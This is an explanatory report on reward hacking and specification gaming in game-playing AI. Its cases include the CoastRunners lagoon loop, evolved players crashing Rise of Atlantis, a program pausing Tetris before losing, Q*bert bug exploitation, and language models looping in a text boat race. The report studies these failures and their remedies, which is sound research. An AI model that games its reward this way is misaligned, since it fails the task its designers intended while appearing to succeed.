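# Reward hacking and unintended strategies in game-playing AI agents, from evolved strategy bots to language models

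## What counts as an unintended strategy in a game

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI agent a high score on the measure used to train or judge it but fails at the task its designers intended. Researchers also call it specification gaming. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. Much of the evidence comes from games, which take few resources to run and come with a score. A person watching a recording can also usually tell whether the agent is playing the game. The cases in this report range from programs evolved to play strategy games, around 2008, to the language models of 2026.

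### Learning from a score

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a game called the boat race, which is small enough to work through by hand and is modelled on a case from the video game CoastRunners. The board is five cells by five. Walls fill the border and the centre, leaving a ring of eight cells for the boat, and every second cell of the ring has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent, the program that steers the boat, can move left, right, up or down. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for driving onto an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow. An episode, or one run of the game, lasts 100 steps. The designers want the boat to complete laps as fast as possible.

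In reinforcement learning the agent learns such a game by trial and error. At each step it observes the board, picks a move and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that links what it observes to what it does; a stochastic policy gives each possible move a probability instead of always choosing the same one. Early in training the moves are close to random, and the learning algorithm then makes a move more likely if good rewards tend to follow it. What the algorithm tries to raise is the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

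G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leike and colleagues trained their agents with γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Many algorithms estimate the return that each move will lead to. After every step, they shift the estimate for the move just taken towards the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next move, so the 3 points on an arrow tile gradually raise the value of the moves that lead up to it.

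Evolutionary search finds a policy without having to estimate the value of any single move. It needs only replication, variation and selection, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). For the boat race, a researcher could generate a hundred random policies, each a list of the numbers that set a small neural network, and run each one for an episode. A policy's total reward is its fitness. The program copies the fitter policies with small random changes, discards the rest and repeats the process. *Neuroevolution in Games* (Risi and Togelius, 2014) reports that this typically takes hundreds or thousands of rounds.

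Both methods learn only from the rewards, and in the boat race a boat can earn the same rewards without completing laps. A boat that goes round the ring enters an arrow tile on every second step, so its rewards run +2, −1, +2, −1. A boat that repeatedly drives onto one arrow tile and backs off gets the same sequence. After 100 steps each has 50 points, and their returns are equal under any discount factor. Leike and colleagues therefore keep a second score, which the agent never receives, that counts net clockwise laps. The lapping boat scores 12.5 and the boat that moves back and forth scores 0.

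An agent that learns from the arrow reward alone discovers the shuffle by itself. For *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a paper on exploring alternative versions of a trained network, the researchers needed well-behaved boats to start from, so they had to train them on the hidden score.

### Why the score is a proxy

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) did much to establish the practice of training agents on game score. It introduced software that turns games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement learning problems. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame. The emulator is fast, running at up to 6,000 frames per second compared with 60 in ordinary play, and because outside companies designed the games, researchers cannot have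 tailored them to their own algorithms. Using score as the reward also works for dozens of games without anyone having to specify what each game is about.

A game's score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warn in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what human players would consider the main goal. They still used score because it was the most common measure of performance.

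Often the agent does not learn from the score itself. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) trained one network design on seven games whose scores differ widely in scale, and replaced every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 to keep the learning stable. A target worth 10 points and a target worth 500 then count the same during training, so hitting two of the small targets earns more reward than hitting one of the large ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that this replacement is often acceptable but is a different problem from maximising the original score. Researchers also usually train on discounted rewards and report undiscounted totals, which is another difference between the training objective and the reported score.

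Rewarding the real goal directly often doesn't work, because in a long game an untrained agent may never reach the goal and so have nothing to learn from. Designers respond with shaping rewards, which are extra points for intermediate steps. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that these rewards make hard tasks learnable but also replace the true objective with a proxy. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

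Potential-based shaping is known to be safe in the limited sense that it does not change which policy is best. The designer assigns every situation a number and adds the discounted change in that number to the agent's reward, so a step back loses roughly what the step forward gained. The arrow reward in the boat race lacks this property, because the agent gains 3 for entering a tile and loses nothing for backing out.

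### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the two rewards are unhackable. Three ways of playing the boat race for 100 steps show what the definition catches, with points as the proxy and laps as the true return:

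| Policy | Proxy return (points) | True return (laps) |
|---|---|---|
| Laps without a mistake | 50 | 12.5 |
| Laps, but bumps into a wall on every fifth step | 20 | 10 |
| Shuffles back and forth on one arrow tile | 50 | 0 |

Going from flawless laps to shuffling does not meet the definition, because the proxy return stays at 50. Going from clumsy laps to shuffling does, because the proxy return rises from 20 to 50 while the laps fall from 10 to 0. The second comparison is the one that matters in practice, because an agent halfway through training plays much more like the clumsy boat than the flawless one.

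A proxy can leave out part of the true reward and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the proxy covers only the attic and the bedroom, no change of plan can raise the proxy value and lower the true value. If it covers only the attic, it is hackable, because switching from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning the attic alone raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

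Their main theorem covers the case where the agent may use any policy, including stochastic ones. An unhackable pair then exists only in two uninteresting cases: either one of the rewards gives every policy the same return, or the two rewards rank all policies in exactly the same order. The boat race shows why randomness matters. Suppose the clumsy boat in the table is replaced by one that pushes against a wall for the whole episode, for −100 points and 0 laps. There is no reversal among these three policies, so on this short list the proxy is unhackable. Suppose we then add an agent that chooses at random before the race, with a 90% chance of lapping flawlessly and a 10% chance of pushing against the wall. It averages 35 points and 11.25 laps. Shuffling scores more points than this agent but completes fewer laps, so the pair is now hackable.

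The general proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each situation is multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there. A reward function is therefore like a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two rewards point in different directions, and the policy can shift its probabilities a little in every way, then some small shift raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. A finite list of policies has gaps between its members, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists for such a list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this second result, which fails if the frequencies of all the listed policies lie on a single line.

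The theorem doesn't predict that hacking will happen, since a harmful policy may exist without training ever coming near it. Its definition makes practically every game score hackable, including scores that have never caused trouble, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts excellent behaviour that earns few points, which an agent trying to maximise points is unlikely to find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to everyday usage. The proxy must track the true reward under some ordinary baseline policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that baseline.

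### Surprise, failure and hacking

A strategy can be surprising without being reward hacking. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game went against a convention that Go players learn as children. The move was a "shoulder hit", which players make on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, recalled that some players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was both what its training rewarded and what its designers wanted. Lehman and colleagues note that surprise depends on the experimenter, and they distinguish solutions that exceed expectations from those that exploit a badly chosen fitness measure.

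An agent can also fail because it gets stuck. When Bellemare and colleagues tested their first Atari agents, the best performer in Tennis was a baseline that took no action and lost no points because it was essentially not playing. Scoring takes a fairly elaborate sequence of actions, while avoiding losses is simple, so a learner that becomes passive gets little feedback that would lead it to start playing. An agent that won rallies would score higher and also play more in the spirit of the game, so the score is not at fault. Getting better at raising the score would fix this problem, whereas it makes reward hacking worse.

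Plain incompetence is a separate category, marked by a low score and no real strategy, but these categories overlap in real data. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of the boat race, with 50 steps per episode and no explanation of the aim. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps and averaged 24.07 visible points, close to the 25 that the rules allow in 50 steps, and 48.42 on the hidden score. GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells and continued even after noting the oscillation in its written reasoning. Çağatan and Zhao call this reward hacking, yet GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43 visible points and 12.66 hidden ones, both lower than the lapping model's scores. It had found the flaw in the reward but gained little from it, so "stuck" describes it at least as well as "reward hacking".

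Poor play can look like an unintended strategy. Of the two weakest models, GPT-4.1-mini scored slightly higher than Qwen3-235B-Instruct on visible points (−18.98 against −19.94) but lower on the hidden score (−14.00 against −9.06). Taken literally, this is a reversal of the kind Skalse and colleagues define, but the visible gap is smaller than the spread between runs, and both models were simply playing badly. A good hidden score can mislead too. In another game, which tests whether an agent will accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well because it mistook the off-switch tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

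### Whose intention counts

All of these judgments depend on knowing what the designers wanted, which the reward does not specify. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to know that shuffling on one tile is a less valid way to earn reward than driving round the track. Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 on the same spectrum as a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but flipped the red block over instead, because its reward depended on the height of that block's bottom face. They know of no objective way to separate the two. They add that the answer depends on the purpose of the work, so a loophole that earns the maximum reward is a success for someone testing a learning algorithm but a failure for someone who needs the blocks stacked.

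Human players disagree about this too. Speedrunners, who race to finish games as fast as possible, prize glitches that let them skip whole levels, and many of their communities rank runs with and without glitches separately. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* lists speedrunning and financial arbitrage as examples of what a poorly chosen approximation makes possible. Clipping through a wall can help a speedrunner set a world record, but the same trick can undermine a benchmark when an agent uses it. The developers of a commercial game and the researchers who train agents on it may also have wanted different things. A claim that a strategy was unintended is therefore strongest when the researchers stated their aim before they saw the result.

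Dharna and colleagues divide unintended strategies by whether the fault lies in the reward or the environment. A reward flaw is a fault in what earns reward, which the agent can exploit within the game's ordinary mechanics, as the shuffling boat does. An environment flaw is a bug, omission or gap in the game or its surrounding software that lets the agent bypass the challenge. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the game's rewards and rules define the task together.

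## Early programs that crashed or paused the game, 2008 to 2013

Before deep neural networks became the usual basis for game-playing agents, simpler programs avoided defeat by stopping the game. In 2008, a genetic algorithm evolved several strategy-game players that found ways to crash the game. In 2013, a program that used search to play Nintendo games paused Tetris just before it would have lost.

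### Crashing Rise of Atlantis

In *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) investigated whether evolved players could do some of the work of human game testers. They used Rise of Atlantis, a turn-based strategy game then in development at the Technical University of Braunschweig. Each turn, a player gives orders to heroes and to troops of ordinary people, who gather resources, trade with settlements and fight. The researchers hoped to find bugs, strategies so strong that nobody would play any other way, and options that were never worth choosing.

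Student teams wrote three kinds of computer player, and a genetic algorithm tuned the players' settings. In the simplest kind, the "swarm", each unit acted on motives such as hunger, fear and loneliness, and the genes determined which actions each motive favoured.

The algorithm selected players through matches against each other, with no score to maximise. It started with 128 players, repeatedly drew two at random and deleted the loser of their match until 32 remained. It then bred new players by combining the genes of random survivors and changing about one gene in each. The process ran for about 24 hours. If every match has a loser, an average player has a 25% chance of surviving a round of deletions.

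Several players developed ways to crash the game. Salge and colleagues explain that this ability was an advantage because losing made a player more likely to be deleted, and a crashed match had no loser. They don't describe what the algorithm did with the two opponents after a crash. If it kept both, a player that crashed every match was certain to survive, however badly it played.

One crash came from the way the game tracked troop sizes. The game stores the size of a troop as a whole number and removes the troop when deaths bring that number to exactly zero. The evolved player left a hero without food for a long time, which made the hero worse at every task, including recruiting. When the starving hero hired a troop, the game could calculate its size as zero people. The next death took the count to −1, so the game never removed the troop. These "zombie" units could not die, produced food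 and gold every turn, and crashed the game when it simulated a battle.

Troops normally consume one unit of food and one piece of gold per person each turn, so a troop of −1 people presumably earned both. Starving the hero may have spread because it gave the player free food and gold, because it crashed matches, or both. A run in which crashes counted as defeats could have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report one.

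The study aimed to find flaws in the game, and the team discovered the crashes while examining the evolved players. The crashes were useful to the team because human testers would instinctively have avoided starving a hero. The swarm players were best at finding bugs because they ran faster and went through more generations.

Other players found strategies within the rules. One hired as many troops as possible, set them all to harvesting grain, sold the surplus and spent the money on more troops, so its army grew exponentially. Grain normally sold for two gold pieces and no price could fall below one, so oversupply could not make it worthless. The strategy disappeared when the developers changed that limit. Unlike the crashes, it was a way of winning, which the algorithm was supposed to select for, and the fault lay in the game's design. The developers kept another habit, hiring more troops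 early on than a player could support later, because they thought people would enjoy it.

The entry for Rise of Atlantis in *Specification Gaming Examples*, Krakovna's catalogue of such cases, consists of two sentences from the paper. It is accurate but omits the zombie units and the fact that the researchers were looking for bugs.

### Inferring what winning means

Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, wrote a program to play many games without a description of any of them. The paper appeared at SIGBOVIK, a conference known for joke papers, with a disclaimer that the work was real. The games ran on the Nintendo Entertainment System, which has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. Games for this console usually store values such as the score, the current level and the player's position at fixed places in that memory. Murphy assumed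 that winning always means some of these numbers go up.

The program started from a short recording of a person playing. For Super Mario Bros., the recording lasted about 4,000 frames, or a little over a minute. The program saved the contents of memory at every frame, then looked for bytes whose values tended to rise.

A single byte can be a misleading measure of progress. After level 4 of world 1, Mario goes to level 1 of world 2, so the level byte falls. Murphy therefore used a lexicographic ordering, which compares several bytes in order of importance, much as words are ordered letter by letter in a dictionary. The pair (2, 1) ranks above (1, 4) because its first number is larger, and the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal.

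To build an ordering, the program starts with an empty list and adds memory locations one at a time. It considers only the steps of the recording in which all the bytes already on the list stay the same. A location qualifies if its value never falls during those steps and rises at least once. The program adds a random qualifying location to the end of the list and repeats until none qualifies.

One ordering is not enough, because a random choice may produce a useless one, and even a good player sometimes has to step back to get round an obstacle. The program therefore builds many orderings, some from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it and some from widely spaced frames. It gives each ordering a weight:

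w = max(0, V(last frame) − V(first frame))

Here V is the rank of a frame's value among all the values the ordering took during the recording, scaled from 0 to 1. An ordering that starts low and ends high gets a large weight.

A bug in this step shows how much Mario's play depended on the inferred goal. Early versions wrongly gave credit to orderings that started high. In level 1-2, Mario would jump onto a ledge, collect four coins and stay there until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on the problem, mostly trying to improve the search for good moves. After he corrected the weights, Mario collected the coins, jumped down and finished the level.

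The method has no way to filter out meaningless numbers, so an ordering may include the score but also a frame counter or the current position in the background music, both of which rise whatever the player does.

### Searching for a good future

The rest of the program looks for button presses that make the orderings rise. It runs the game in an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save a game, try some inputs and return to exactly the same point. The inputs come from the human recording, cut into pieces of ten frames, or a sixth of a second. The program joins these pieces into 40 possible futures of 50 to 800 frames each, and then repeats four steps:

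1. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. It plays every candidate in the emulator, followed by each of the 40 futures, and gives the candidate credit for the futures in which the orderings rise.
3. It commits to the candidate with the most credit.
4. It replaces the worst futures with random ones or altered copies of the best, and extends those that have become too short.

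The program therefore tried about 1,600 continuations for every sixth of a second of play, and an hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of the game. The search needed long futures because a character's death barely changes the memory at first. The orderings register the loss only when the game sends the character back to an earlier point.

During development, Murphy's search sometimes favored doing nothing. An extra step made successful inputs more common in later futures, and "press no buttons" could take over until every future consisted of waiting. Waiting looked like progress because the frame counters and the music kept advancing. Murphy responded by limiting how common any one input could become and keeping some futures random.

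### Pausing Tetris

The program was very bad at Tetris, in which the player fits falling pieces into complete rows. Murphy judged its placement of the pieces to be worse than random. Placing a piece earns a few points, which probably counted as progress and so favored stacking pieces quickly over packing them together. The program never completed a row. When the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

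The program could pause the game because the human recording included the start button, which takes the player through the menus at the beginning and pauses the game later. The search could then use that button at any time. The paper doesn't analyse the Tetris pause in detail, but Murphy's explanation of pausing in another game, Bubble Bobble, probably applies. Some bytes, such as the position in the music, keep rising during a pause. Near the end of the Tetris game, every future without a pause soon led to defeat, which presumably reset the score and other bytes. Pausing preserved those bytes while the music advanced. Pressing start again would have led to defeat, so the program's objective didn't favour resuming.

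The program found the pause by trying inputs in the emulator during a single run, not by learning from earlier defeats. Murphy noticed it in the program's recording of its play.

The program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game in which a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles, and there the pause helped it play. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, and used up its poor futures and generated new ones while the monsters stood still. When it found a promising future, it resumed the game and killed three monsters in quick succession. Murphy was reluctant to ban the start button and suggested letting the search skip a turn instead.

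The program was more likely to let its character die when the death did little harm to its objective. Earlier in Bubble Bobble, it had wasted its lives because dying was a quick way to return the dinosaur to its starting corner, which the orderings treated as progress. The catalogue describes these deaths as deliberate, which goes further than Murphy's account. In Super Mario Bros., Mario finished level 1-2 and immediately jumped into the first pit of level 1-3. According to Murphy, the death set Mario back by only one screen, the number of lives was not part of the objective, and the other futures were probably making little progress.

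The program also exploited a bug in Super Mario Bros. that helped it get closer to the end of a level. The game counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downwards, even if the enemy is above him. Once, Mario bounced off one enemy and rose towards the feet of another. He had just begun to fall when they touched, so the game counted a second stomp, and the extra bounce carried him to a platform he could not otherwise have reached.

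### When not finishing is the best result

The crashes and the Tetris pause have the same incentive behind them. Suppose a game pays +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if it never finishes:

| Outcome | Simple payoff | Evolved player in Rise of Atlantis | Murphy's program in Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win, or keep scoring | +1 | Stays in the population | Score and counters rise |
| Lose | −1 | Is deleted | Score and other bytes probably reset |
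| Never finish | 0 | Stays, if a crash deletes nobody | Score stays and some counters rise |

If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and an unfinished game 0, a player whose chance of winning is p can expect an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from playing on. Stopping is therefore better whenever p is below one half, and once the player can no longer win, never finishing the game is the best available outcome.

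Rise of Atlantis may have offered an even stronger incentive to stop play than Tetris did. If a crash deleted nobody, it was worth as much as a win, so even a strong player gained nothing in that match by playing on. The Tetris program had a reason to keep playing while it could still score, and it paused only when defeat was close.

An agent that discounts later rewards can also gain by stalling when it cannot stop the game permanently, because a delayed loss counts for less.

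The same incentive appears in other settings. The catalogue lists a 2014 follow-up by Murphy in which the program, about to lose a hockey game, used a bug to make an opposing player disappear and force a draw. StarCraft II agents later avoided defeat by moving their buildings. Lehman and colleagues describe a case outside games. An evolutionary system for repairing software had to keep its programs' processor use below a limit, and it produced programs that slept forever because sleeping didn't count as processor use.

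One remedy is to count an unfinished game as a loss. Stopping is then worth −1, so playing on is never worse, whatever the chance of winning. But a two-player game also needs a way to determine which player caused the crash. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 class tournament in which student programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board and forfeited the match if they crashed. One evolved program won many of its matches by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

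## CoastRunners and Atari: high scores without the intended play

In December 2016 OpenAI reported that an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners had learned to drive in circles. The small boat race that Leike and colleagues built a year later imitates this case. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets laid out along the route and none for progress round the course, though most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI had put the game into an internal benchmark for racing because it expected the score to reflect how well an agent raced (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

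The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and keep knocking over three targets, timing each circuit to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and about 20% more on average than human players, so a table of benchmark scores would have listed it as better than people at racing.

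OpenAI did not publish the raw scores, the learning algorithm or the number of training runs, so its post shows that the behaviour occurred but not how often training on this game leads to it.

OpenAI ran CoastRunners, a web game, on Universe, software it had introduced earlier that month in *Universe* (2016). An agent on Universe sees the pixels on a screen and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can use many kinds of program. OpenAI's documentation lists Atari games, Flash games and browser tasks separately. Some later accounts describe the setup differently. Dharna and colleagues, for example, call CoastRunners an Atari game and place it in the Arcade Learning Environment.

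The points for hitting targets were the game's own score, and OpenAI mentions no other reward. Krakovna and colleagues call these points a shaping reward, which wrongly suggests that OpenAI added them to help the agent learn to finish. The game's developers may well have placed the targets to draw human players along the route, but the agent had no separate reward for reaching the end. This affects which remedies could have worked.

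The fault also depended on the game's layout. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems reasonable until the items respawn. They add that the agent would probably not have circled forever on a track without a lagoon. StarCraft II agents later exploited another renewable source of reward, regenerating enemy shields.

OpenAI proposed several remedies. An agent could imitate recordings of people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could judge the agent's episodes, and even a little of this feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that races are usually for finishing. OpenAI warned that this last method could transfer the wrong lesson, for instance that driving off the road matters little because most racing games give it a small penalty. Researchers later trained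 Atari agents on human judgements, and some of those agents exploited the model learned from the judgements.

### Why a loop can be worth more than finishing

Suppose a race takes 500 steps to finish and pays 100 points at the line, and a loop beside the track pays 1 point every 10 steps. With a discount factor γ, the two plans are worth

finishing: 100γ⁵⁰⁰

looping for ever: γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + γ³⁰ + … = γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

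The table also includes a loop that a time limit cuts off after 600 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Finish at step 500 | Loop for 600 steps | Loop for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 99.5 |
| 0.9999 | 95.1 | 58.2 | 999.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | no limit |

With the 600-step limit, the loop collects only 60 points, so finishing gives the higher score. An agent with γ = 0.99 would still choose the loop because it discounts a reward 500 steps away by more than 99%, which makes the loop worth about 14 times as much as finishing. With γ = 0.999, the agent would choose to finish.

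Without a time limit, the loop eventually earns more points than finishing does, and a higher γ increases the difference. At γ = 0.99, the reward for finishing would have to be about 1,440 points to match the endless loop. In CoastRunners, the agent's undiscounted score was higher than a normal race could produce, so a higher γ would not have given it a reason to leave the lagoon.

Researchers keep discounting rewards because Atari agents generally score better when trained that way, according to Machado and colleagues, who also note that discounting discourages agents from postponing points. A loop is also easier to learn than a full course, because an agent still moving almost at random will reach a reward 10 steps away long before it completes a course of 500 steps.

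### Rewarding progress without creating a loop

A shaping reward for moving in the right direction can also create a loop. Klassen (2016) gives an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where a bicycle moves along a short line of positions leading to a goal. Each step loses 1 point and reaching the goal gains 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1. Each trip forward and back therefore gains 1 point, and a bicycle that repeats it for long enough scores more than one that rides to the goal.

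Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping avoids this problem. If Φ(s) is the number that the designer assigns to situation s, called its potential, the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

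F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that any policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse. When γ is 1, it is easy to see why loops stop paying. If an agent passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and back to s₀, its bonuses are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, however long the loop is. If Klassen's bicycle has potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line, a step forward earns 2 points as before, but a step back now loses 4. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

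When γ is below 1, the bonuses around a single loop may not cancel. Over n steps, their discounted sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the sum approaches −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. In a game that ends, the designer must give all endings the same potential, usually zero, or the bonuses will favour some endings over others.

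The general proof uses the rule that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same rule for the game with the bonus. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action available in situation s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward that lacks the bonus's form, apart from simple rescaling, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. They trace several well-known failures of shaping to such changes.

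The theorem alone would not have fixed CoastRunners. It guarantees that the bonus preserves the best policy for the original reward, which in CoastRunners was the score, and circling scored higher than racing. OpenAI would first have had to write a reward for finishing. It could then have used progress along the track as the potential, and circling the lagoon would have earned nothing. In a race of several laps, the potential also has to count completed laps, because a potential based only on position also returns to its starting value after a full lap of the track.

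### Q\*bert: a bait and a bug

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while avoiding enemies. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and changing every cube completes the level. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple form of evolutionary search from the 1970s. Each round tests 798 altered copies of a neural network and forms the next network from a weighted average of the alterations in the 50 that scored highest. The method compares the scores of whole episodes, so it doesn't need to discount later rewards. An episode continues after the player loses a life, so a strategy can lose lives to gain points.

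In one solution, the agent gathered some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, and the agent repeated this over and over. It stayed within the game's ordinary rules, so the problem was what the game rewarded.

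Another solution used a bug. The agent completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before the episode's time limit.

The bug did not work every time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the trained network 30 times, starting each run with a random delay of up to 30 steps without input, and 22 of the runs produced low scores. They report a mean of 263,242 with a standard deviation of 433,050. A simple calculation shows that the 8 successful runs account for both numbers. Suppose that every successful run scored H and every other run scored L:

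mean: (8H + 22L) / 30 = 263,242

standard deviation: (H − L) × √(8/30 × 22/30) = 433,050

The square root is about 0.442, so H − L is about 979,000. The equations then give roughly 981,000 points for a success and 2,100 for a failure. If the researchers used the sample standard deviation, which divides by 29 instead of 30, the results are about 969,000 and 6,500. Either way, a success scores close to the reported million.

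The average therefore doesn't represent any individual run. It is about 20 times the 13,455 points scored by the human player who is researchers' usual standard for this game, but nearly three quarters of the runs probably ended well below that score. Two more training runs with the same method produced networks that averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why the game behaved as it did. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade version, told BBC News that the behavior "certainly doesn't look right" and that he would not expect to see it in the arcade (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). The agents had played the Atari home console version, whose code Davis did not know.

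BBC News also reported that no human player was believed to have found the trick, which may be wrong. In a thread that LS650 (2018) started on an Atari forum, one player recalled seeing the same thing once on a real console. Another proposed an explanation in 2020 but had not reproduced the bug to check it. The countdown that ends a level sits in memory directly after a list of the enemies' horizontal positions. If an enemy ends up one row too low, the game may keep writing its position over the countdown, which then never reaches zero. The collectors' site Atari Compendium now credits the Freiburg researchers with finding more than one Q\*bert glitch.

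In 2017, Machado and colleagues had also mentioned that an agent could exploit bugs in Q\*bert with a perfectly timed sequence of moves. They cited a personal communication and did not describe the bugs, so it is unclear whether they meant the same bug.

### Memorised play and sticky actions

Perfect timing is possible because the Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, each game starts in the same state and the same button presses always produce the same result. An agent can therefore score well by memorising a sequence of presses, without learning to respond to the screen.

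Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, a crude method that relies on the game repeating itself exactly. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. A random delay at the start does little to stop such methods, since the game is still predictable once it begins. Some of the networks that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on Q\*bert earned exactly the same score in all 30 test runs, despite the delays.

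Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. At every time step, the environment has a fixed probability, usually 0.25, of repeating the agent's previous action rather than taking the new one. A change of action then takes effect immediately three times out of four, so a memorised sequence with 10 changes has a 5.6% chance of running exactly on time, and one with 50 changes has less than one chance in a million. An agent that watches the screen can usually correct for a late move.

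They tested the Brute alongside DQN, the neural-network method that had made Atari a popular test for reinforcement learning. These are the average scores:

| Game | Brute, predictable game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, predictable game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
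| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute went from scoring about twice as much as DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders to less than a quarter as much. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default. Its developers found that sticky actions typically lower scores but don't change which of two learning agents scores higher.

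Sticky actions would probably make the Q\*bert bug harder to trigger if it depends on exact timing. They do not remove the incentive to circle in a lagoon, because an agent that can see when the targets reappear can adjust its course after a delayed turn and still score points from the loop.

### Loops and clipped rewards

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found loops in five games. They trained Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, on 61 games, always with sticky actions. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent kept taking the same bonus until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. They trained each agent only once on most games, so their results are better evidence that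 such loops occur than of how common they are.

Unlike the loop in CoastRunners, these loops scored badly. Toromanoff and colleagues describe them as suboptimal policies that the agent found quickly and then spent the rest of its training on. Under the earlier distinction between being stuck and reward hacking, the Bank Heist agent looks more like it was stuck, since playing properly would have earned a higher score.

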